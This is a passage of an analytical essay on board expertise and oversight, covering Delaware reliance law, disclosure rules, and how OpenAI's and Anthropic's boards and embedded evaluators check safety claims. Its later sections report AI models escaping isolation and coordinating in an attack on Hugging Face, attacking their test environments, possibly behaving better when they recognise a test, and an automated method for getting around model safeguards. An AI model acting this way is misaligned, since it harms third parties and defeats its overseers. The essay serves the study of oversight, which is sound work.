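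The section sets stricter conditions for relying on outside experts than on the company's own officers. Directors who rely on an outsider must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's competence, and the board or someone else acting on the company's behalf must have chosen the person with reasonable care. As the section is worded, directors who rely on an officer need only do so in good faith. A chief executive is an officer, and usually has more to gain from a favourable report than an outside engineer does.

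Directors' reliance on others must be in good faith. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest condition for relying on experts. In *Van Gorkom*, the directors could not use what the chief executive told them as a defense, partly because he knew too little about the deal himself. Directors also can't rely in good faith on something they know to be false.

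This limit affects technical directors more than lay ones. Suppose a chief executive reports that a new medical test gives the right answer 99% of the time. A lawyer on the board believes the figure and votes to release the test. An engineer notices that 99% of the samples came from healthy people, so a test that called everyone healthy would have scored just as well. The lawyer can rely on the report, but the engineer has to object or at least ask for better evidence, so a director who wants an easier job is better off without the expertise.

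In *Expert Directors*, Edwards (2019) writes that experts are harder to recruit because of a decision in which a Delaware court arguably held an expert director to a higher standard. The best-known decision of this kind is *Emerging Communications* (2004), which concerned the buyout of a telephone company at far too low a price. The court held one director, Salvatore Muoio, liable because his knowledge of finance and telecommunications gave him strong reason to believe the price was unfair. Several directors who approved the same price without that knowledge were not held liable.

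But experts face less legal risk when the complaint is that they failed to notice something. After the financial crisis, shareholders sued Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. Most of these directors served on the audit and risk committee, and the bank's filings described them as financial experts. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court refused to hold their oversight to a higher standard. Wachtell Lipton's *Chancery Court Affirms Business Judgment Rule Protection in Dismissing Allegations* (2009) quotes the court's view that oversight duties are not meant to make directors, "even expert directors", personally liable for such failures.

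The two rulings are consistent, because Muoio voted for a price he had reason to think was wrong, while Citigroup's directors failed to foresee a crash. A technical director has little reason to worry about liability after reading the evidence, missing a flaw and later admitting the mistake, but has more after seeing the flaw and voting for the product anyway.

### Where regulators do ask for expertise

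Lawmakers have gone further mainly in accounting and finance, and often after a scandal or a crisis.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it asks | Can a board without an expert comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | US public companies | Disclose whether the audit committee has a financial expert | Yes, if it explains why it has none |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Large US bank groups | Put someone on the risk committee who has managed risk at large, complex firms | No |
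| EU Capital Requirements Directive, 2013 | Banks in the European Union | Have enough knowledge, as a board, to understand the bank's main risks | No |
| New York cybersecurity regulation, as amended in 2023 | Financial firms that the state licenses | Understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it | Yes, with help from advisers |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, requires companies to disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert and, if not, to explain why. Companies may comply by disclosing that they have none, but hardly any do. Every company in the random sample that Lowry and colleagues drew in 2020 disclosed an expert. The disclosure rule therefore seems to have worked almost like a requirement to have one, perhaps because companies don't want to explain to shareholders why they don't.

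The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a financial expert broadly, however. It requires an understanding of accounting principles and internal controls, but people can gain this by supervising those who prepare the accounts. A former chief executive who oversaw a finance chief can therefore qualify. The SEC also stated that being named a financial expert brings no extra liability, which removed one reason for refusing the title. Regulators writing a similar rule for technical directors would face the same choice between a strict definition, which would exclude most candidates, and a loose one, which would admit former executives who have not read a test report in years.

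European bank regulators come closest to checking whether a board understands what it oversees. The European Central Bank assesses the directors of the largest banks in the euro area and can reject candidates who lack sufficient knowledge and experience. Each director must know enough for the role, but only the board as a whole must understand the main risks, so a specialist can make up for colleagues' gaps. The assessment can establish what directors know, but it can't make them use that knowledge to restrain management. At the German cooperative banks described earlier, more financial expertise was associated with more risk.

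New York's regulator first proposed that boards have "sufficient expertise and knowledge" of cybersecurity or be advised by people who had it. The final rule requires "sufficient understanding", which may include the use of advisers. The change lets firms keep their existing directors, but a board that doesn't understand cybersecurity must judge whether its own understanding is sufficient.

Edwards offers a principle for deciding which subjects need an expert director, based on the time directors take to inform themselves. An expert needs less time to reach the same understanding, and the saving is greatest when a risk is hard to measure and possibly catastrophic, and when ordinary business experience doesn't equip directors to judge how management is handling it. Financial misreporting and cybersecurity both meet these conditions. Advanced AI appears to as well, but regulators would find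 an AI expert harder to define than an accountant, because the field has no equivalent of an accounting licence.

### The disclosure rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that public companies name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. Senators had introduced bills with a similar aim in 2017 and 2019, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley rule. The proposal would not have required companies to appoint an expert. But a company that named nobody would have drawn attention to the gap, because investors would know that it had to disclose any expert it had. They could then learn from its silence, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model.

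Supporters thought investors deserved to know whether any director understood one of the company's most serious risks. Opponents replied that the rule would push thousands of companies to compete for a small number of candidates, and some feared it would make the named directors targets. In July 2023 the SEC dropped the requirement. It accepted that managers do most cybersecurity work, and that directors with general skills in risk and strategy often oversee them effectively without specialist knowledge.

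The non-expert directors whom Lowry and colleagues interviewed said much the same about themselves, but most of the people who reported to boards disagreed. The SEC did keep a requirement that companies describe the expertise of the managers responsible for cybersecurity, but companies don't have to say whether any director is able to question those managers.

Shapira and Nili think regulators should be wary of pushing one type of expert on every company. From 2019 to 2022, S&P 500 companies added 199 directors classed as cybersecurity experts, but reported expertise grew more than actual expertise. They call this cheap talk, and they warn of "board washing", in which a company advertises an expert to calm its critics while carrying on as before. They also worry that companies under pressure will rush an appointment and fail to prepare the new director for the job.

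A rule that rewards companies for calling directors experts could produce more directors who have the title without the expertise. Shapira and Nili would prefer that regulators make disclosures about expertise credible and comparable. Edwards had earlier suggested that companies state whether they have expert directors, what qualifies them, and how they are expected to improve the board's decisions. OceanGate would have found it awkward to state the qualifications of the retired admiral on its board, who told investigators that he had no expertise in naval engineering or regulation.

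But Shapira and Nili are much more favourable to expertise that is central to a company's business. They consider an aviation safety expert at Boeing a better idea than a climate expert at a software company, because Boeing's board would often use the expert's knowledge. By the same reasoning, their objections are strong against a rule requiring every supermarket chain to appoint an AI specialist, but much weaker against a rule covering only the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

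### What the new AI laws ask of boards

The main AI laws of 2025 and 2026 do not require directors to have expertise. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the company's internal governance, but the law sets no qualifications for directors. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and it sets no qualifications for directors either.

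SB 53's rules on whistleblowers may help boards more. The largest developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its directors, except any director accused in a report. OpenAI's board learned of Microsoft's test in India only because an employee happened to meet a director in a hallway, and a required reporting channel depends less on luck. But directors who receive conflicting accounts of a model's safety will still have to decide which to believe.

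The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but more specific about boards. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make someone, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They also agree to give those overseers adequate resources, including access to information and knowledge. A committee of lay directors with a good staff could meet these terms. OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general go further in some respects, but they bind only OpenAI.

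The new laws may affect boards indirectly, through the Caremark duty. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, that duty generally covers the risk that a company will break the law, not ordinary business risk. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety plan might have broken no law. Now doing so might be illegal, and a court could well regard compliance with the plan as "mission critical" for a company whose main product is an AI model.

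Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk. If judges follow the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings, they will ask whether the directors arranged to receive regular safety reports and responded to obvious warnings. A board with no technical members could pass that test by putting safety on the agenda every quarter and relying in good faith on what the chief executive's staff told it.

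## Can advisers, auditors or outside evaluators do the job instead?

A board with no technical director can train its members, hire an adviser, consult a panel of scientists, use the company's internal auditors or hear from staff directly. In late 2026, two leading AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. How well any of these can replace a technical director depends on who selects and pays the checkers, what they are allowed to see, whether they can reach the board without management's consent, and whether anyone on the board can understand and act on their findings.

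| Substitute | Who selects and pays | What they usually see | Can they reach the board without management? | What the board must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for directors | The board selects, though managers often teach | Nothing beyond the board's papers | Yes, since they are the board | Find the time |
| Adviser to the board | The board selects and the company pays | What the board obtains for them | Yes | Ask the right question and judge the answer |
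| Scientific advisory board | Usually management | What management shows them | Rarely | Find out what the panel thinks |
| Internal audit | The company employs them and the audit committee oversees them | Most company records | Yes | Judge technical findings |
| Staff channel | Nobody selects who speaks up | Their own work | Yes, if the channel bypasses management | Tell real dangers from false alarms |
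| Embedded assessor | So far, the AI company selects | Varies widely | Sometimes | Judge technical findings |

### Training every director

Trained directors can question the chief executive and use what they learn when they vote. But in the cybersecurity interviews, the person training them was often the executive they were supposed to oversee.

A commenter on Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board thought that directors could learn most of what they needed in a year, at 15 hours a week. That is 780 hours, more than three times the 242 hours a year that public company directors report spending on the whole job. Nine independent directors would together spend about 7,000 hours, roughly what three or four people work in a year.

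The commenter replied that directors don't have this time, and suspected that even the three hours a week listed in OpenAI's tax filing was too high, given how little the board seemed to have done that year. Nakasone had taken on two other posts the month before, as founding director of an institute at Vanderbilt University and as a trustee of Saint John's University.

The estimate of what 780 hours would achieve is more plausible. An able person who studied AI for that long, nearly five months full time, could probably read a safety evaluation and notice an obvious gap in it. That person would still struggle to settle a dispute between two leading researchers, and would have to keep studying as the field changed. A board that took the idea seriously would do better to ask one director with free time to do all 780 hours than to ask nine directors to do a few dozen each, though it would then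 still be relying on a technical director, one it had trained itself.

### Advisers and scientific panels

A board can hire outside experts much faster than its members can learn a technical subject. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies must let their audit committees hire advisers and must pay those advisers, so management can't block an appointment by refusing the money.

An outside review is a much better check when the board chooses the reviewer. Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and each of five consulting firms independently has a 20% chance of missing it. If the directors pick a firm at random, they have a 20% chance of receiving a clean report. If management can sound out all five and hire whichever seems most favourable, the chance rises to 67%, even if every consultant is honest.

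An adviser also answers only the question it was hired to answer. If a board asks whether the company carried out its safety tests properly, a competent adviser may truthfully say yes, even though the tests were so easy that a dangerous product would have passed them. A director who understood the tests would have asked whether they could detect the danger. Lay directors may have little reason to ask more, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert.

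Most advisers deliver a report and leave, so they are absent when the chief executive disputes it in front of the board. A board can fix this by keeping an adviser on a long contract and inviting them to meetings. The adviser could then ask follow-up questions much as a technical director would, and the board could replace them without waiting for an election if their knowledge became outdated. This is probably the best substitute for an ordinary company that can't find a suitable director. However, the adviser has no vote and may soften criticism in the hope that the directors will renew the contract.

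Scientific advisory boards are a much weaker check. These panels of outside scientists are common at biotechnology companies, where managers usually appoint them for advice on research and may pay them partly in shares. Even a panel of excellent scientists chosen this way may never tell the directors anything. In April 2016, about six months after the Wall Street Journal had exposed the company, Theranos announced a scientific and medical advisory board that included specialists in laboratory medicine. An earlier panel would have helped only if it had seen the comparisons between fingertip and ordinary blood samples and been free to report on them directly to the directors.

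### Internal auditors and staff

Internal auditors are employees who examine whether a company's controls and risk management work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and should be independent of the managers they examine. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that the companies building the most advanced AI models should have internal auditors. He thinks they could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers someone to contact.

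An internal auditor could have caught some of the discrepancies at OpenAI through routine checks. When Sam Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, it was up to Helen Toner to ask for the documents. An auditor would have compared every release with the panel's decisions, including those nobody had mentioned to the directors, such as Microsoft's test in India.

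Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, because an auditor with a background in accounting can establish that a team ran the required safety tests, but judging whether the tests were any good takes research experience. The company would have to recruit auditors from the people who could otherwise be building its models.

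Employees already know where many of the problems are, so a board can also arrange to hear from them directly. California now requires the largest AI developers to pass employees' reports of catastrophic risks to directors every quarter. Employees can tell the board about problems it had no reason to ask about, which advisers working to a contract or auditors following a plan will not reliably do.

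But directors then have to decide which reports to believe. If one report in ten describes a real danger and they can't tell which, they must either investigate all ten or ask management, which the reports may be about. George Shultz, a Theranos director, heard the truth about the company from his grandson but couldn't check it himself, so he could only choose whom to trust. An adviser or auditor with technical knowledge could sort the reports for a lay board, so these substitutes for expert directors work better together than alone.

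### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. An evaluator who sees only the finished product learns little about that use, or about how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which much of the risk depends on.

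Assessors who work inside a company are meant to see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

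Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It says they need expertise and independence, and that independence includes owning no shares in the company. Supporters of technical directors want directors to have both qualities, but few boards have a member who does.

METR had much more access to AI companies for its 2026 report than for a review it did in 2025. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence was documents the company chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. Each company also received a private report, which its directors could have asked to read.

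METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large test of how much outsiders can learn. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the increase.

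METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company privately put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

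The public statement may well have been true, and the private version said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a director who heard only "not yet by a factor of 2" could have thought the factor was 1.3. Any director given both versions would have noticed the difference in tone, but only someone able to work with the underlying figures could show how close to 2 they came.

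The public cannot check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, the company refused to give them the omitted information, saying it could help other developers move faster. White (2026) wrote in the company's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

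Anthropic's directors are in a stronger position than the MPs. They can read METR's published report, and they have good grounds to demand the evidence behind it, because Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. A lay director with full access would have more evidence than the MPs but might not be much better able to judge it.

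A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges wrote that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit.

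Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR lacks those supervisors' legal authority and has not always wanted such a role, since *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. The lack of authority matters less if the findings go to a board, because directors can delay a release or dismiss the chief executive. The social ties are harder to avoid, although management would at least have no influence over the choice of evaluator if the board made it.

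### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Altman promised similar employee-like access at OpenAI on 12 September. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published principles for outside assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

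| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
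| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. The team may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and documents setting out the case for safety. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to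 employee-like access, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions to that committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them.

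This is the clearest route from an embedded assessor to a board in either company's published arrangements. But if Transluce finds something worrying in an unreleased model, outside researchers won't be able to read about it and raise the alarm, so the committee members will have to recognise its importance themselves.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, faces different restrictions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

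Employees who want to tell an assessor something may find it difficult. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the staff's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees who talk to outsiders, "They tell you what you're missing." Toner's colleague learned about the test in India from this kind of unplanned conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

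Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he knew what outside evaluators need because he had been the technical contact for two who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

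Even with better access, assessors can only inform a decision that others make. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would suit a board, because directors could compare the assessor's verdict on a claim with what the chief executive told them about it.

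### Who frames the question and judges the answer?

The two Rubrik executives who warned of a "silo of one" argued in 2026 that an ordinary board can handle such findings if all its members learn the basics. They wrote their article for the National Association of Corporate Directors, which Rubrik helps to fund. The association states that the views are the executives' own.

The executives in the NACD article think it is a mistake to treat cybersecurity like financial reporting, for which boards rushed to find experts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Accounting applies standard rules to past results, but attackers constantly change their methods, so the knowledge of an expert who left the job three years ago may be out of date. They would rather every director felt confident enough to interrupt a presentation, say "I don't understand this", and ask for an explanation in terms of lost revenue,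 harm to customers or trouble with regulators. They also want boards to arrange regular outside testing. If management reports that the company complies with all the usual standards, directors should ask when somebody last tested its defences without warning, and how long the staff took to notice.

This is good advice. It would have improved all the failed boards described earlier, and it reduces the danger that everybody will defer to one expert. But if the answer to the last question is four hours, a lay director doesn't know whether that is excellent or terrible, or whether the staff had practised against the attack the testers used. Someone has to ask what kind of attack it was and judge the reply. If management translates everything into business language, it also chooses what to leave out. The article itself says that appointing a director with security expertise "can be a necessary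 first step".

Directors could also give a test report to an AI model and ask what is missing. No published study seems to have examined how well boards do this, but it could be useful, since a lay director's main weakness is not knowing which tests are customary. But the model would have only the documents the director had, and a director who can't judge an expert's answer will have similar trouble with the model's. At an AI company, the director would have to choose between using the company's own product to check claims about that product and sending confidential papers to a competitor. A model the board could download and run on its own computers would avoid both problems.

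Outside evaluators may make a technical director more valuable. Suppose an assessor identifies 80% of unsafe products, but the chief executive disputes every finding. A lay board that can't follow the argument might side with the assessor half the time, stopping 40% of unsafe products. If a technical director could show the other directors why the correct findings were right, and they acted on 90% of them, the board would stop 72%. The technical director wouldn't have to discover any of the flaws, so the role would suit someone with only five or six hours a week.

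## Who can check technical claims on the boards of AI companies today?

OpenAI and Anthropic check their chief executives in different ways. OpenAI has put two AI safety researchers on a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic lets a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. The trust has mainly chosen experienced executives.

### How OpenAI's board acquired specialists

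The three directors who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 were a physician, a lawyer and a consumer technology executive. The other members were Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor. D'Angelo and Taylor had each been Facebook's chief technology officer, so the board could probably have followed an argument about software, but none of the seven had made a career in AI research.

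Paul Nakasone, who joined that June, had led the National Security Agency and United States Cyber Command. The company's announcement, *OpenAI appoints Retired U.S. Army General Paul M. Nakasone*, stresses the need to protect its training computers and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He can probably judge whether a thief could copy those weights, but judging whether a test would reveal that a model deceives its users takes different knowledge.

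Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI (2024) called him "an invaluable technical director for our governance". In 2023 his team developed an automated way to get around the safeguards of language models, so he can draw on that experience when an executive assures him that a new model's safeguards will hold.

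Kolter also had ties to the industry. When he joined the board, he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Such jobs keep his knowledge current, which seemed to matter in the studies of industry experts. But AI developers are natural customers for a firm like Gray Swan, so he may have some reason to stay on good terms with them.

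When Kolter joined the Safety and Security Committee, Altman was also a member and so helped judge the safety of his own company's products. The committee could only make recommendations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made it an independent body in September 2024, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman among its members. It also gained the power, along with the full board, to delay a release over safety concerns. Senior managers brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, so much of what it knows still comes from people who work for Altman.

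### The commitments of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the plan after OpenAI made several commitments.

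Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. This power is important because the committee would otherwise have to accept management's standards even if they were too lax. To use it in that case, someone on the committee has to notice that the standards are too lax.

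When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not the shareholders' profits. They are therefore not allowed to accept a danger to the public for the shareholders' sake, as the experts on bank boards may have done. But the rule will be hard to enforce, because a director who wants a release for commercial reasons can usually give a reason connected with the mission, such as staying ahead of a less careful competitor.

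Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has not published the contract behind the committee's right of approval or explained how it interprets "safety and security". The right surely covers the release of a new model, but outsiders can't tell whether it also covers a decision to keep running a risky internal experiment.

The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee would keep its rights after a sale of shares to the public. There may be time to settle this, because *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is delaying the sale.

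### What an observer can do

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, because the attorneys general wanted the committee's chair to stay off the company's board. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security.

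In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* overstated his position at the company by reporting that he was joining both boards as a director.

Observers can listen to the chief executive's presentation, read the papers and, on most boards, ask questions. They can't vote on the budget or on dismissing the chief executive. They lack a director's legal right to inspect the company's records, so they depend on what the company has agreed to give them. Kolter's rights mostly cover what the directors receive. If management tells none of the directors about something, as happened with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, he may not hear of it either.

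The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to research, models and employees, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. On paper, this gives Kolter and Christiano a clearer right than most directors have to go around the chief executive and ask to speak to the engineers who ran a test.

The two researchers have no vote on the company's board, but this matters less for releases because the committee holds its own vote on them. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so it now has five with Christiano if nobody has left. If it decides by majority and the two researchers agree, they need to persuade only one colleague, while a lone expert on a typical S&P 500 board of eleven would need to persuade five.

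Kolter and Christiano would find it much harder to remove Altman. The company's board normally makes that decision, and neither of them can vote there. As Foundation directors they can vote to replace the company's directors, but the other Foundation directors are also the company's directors and would be voting on their own removal.

Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a late October 2026 deadline for having a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board. Shortly before he joined, Not For Private Gain had pointed out that OpenAI lacked one. The two directors added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

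### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than listen to presentations. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, what worried it, or whether the company changed anything during the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee had not yet asked management to give up much.

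The requests for information are a good sign, because in the cybersecurity interviews the best-documented contribution of an expert director was choosing which evidence to ask for.

OpenAI's best-known delays came later and concerned a model called Astra. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing Astra's development because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI was following its preparedness framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level, but it judged the safeguards good enough for release and released the model within days.

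Four weeks later OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

The committee presumably reviewed Astra, since it has a right of approval, but OpenAI's account of the first delay doesn't mention the committee. Managers may have acted early because they knew Kolter would read the results, which would be the kind of deterrence described earlier. They may equally have acted because they were worried themselves.

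### What there was to check

The published evidence about Astra suggests questions that a technical member might ask. OpenAI tested the model with requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A lay director would reasonably see a large improvement, but a specialist would also ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The true figure, which the committee would need to know, may be far lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has further safeguards that should stop some of them.

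OpenAI also gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A specialist would want to know how many tests there were, because a model that misbehaves in 5% of tests has a 36% chance of getting through 20 without misbehaving, but almost no chance of getting through 200. The specialist would also ask whether Astra behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

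On 1 September OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date and stressed that it reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in this respect. A committee member who assumed the first result held for all Astra models would have been wrong about the next one.

The committee also had little to compare the safeguards with. Not For Private Gain points out that the preparedness framework did not specify any safeguards for models at the critical level, and that OpenAI put Astra at that level before updating the framework. Lay directors can often check whether a company has met a written standard, but here they had to judge whether new safeguards were adequate, which is much harder without technical knowledge.

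### What reaches the committee

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests that the committee may need better information even more than it needs expertise. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages inside OpenAI's systems from 12 May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that it did not have to stop. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and the company resumed its evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

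Kolter would very probably have been alarmed to learn that isolated agents were coordinating with each other. But it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

The members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. If each puts in the usual five or six hours a week, five members provide 25 to 30 hours in total, less than one full-time employee. Kolter told the Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune published, that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. A few full-time analysts who answered only to the committee would probably help it more than a sixth member.

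Employees can tell the committee what management's papers leave out, but they may be afraid to. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee in the autumn of 2026, a week after OpenAI fired all three from its safety staff. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans, and said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives.

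The three are defending their own conduct, and they deny having leaked information or broken the rules in force at the time. Whether or not they are right, engineering colleagues who suspect that talking to directors or outside experts could get them fired will say less to both, and a technical director can't assess a warning that nobody passes on.

### Experts without ties

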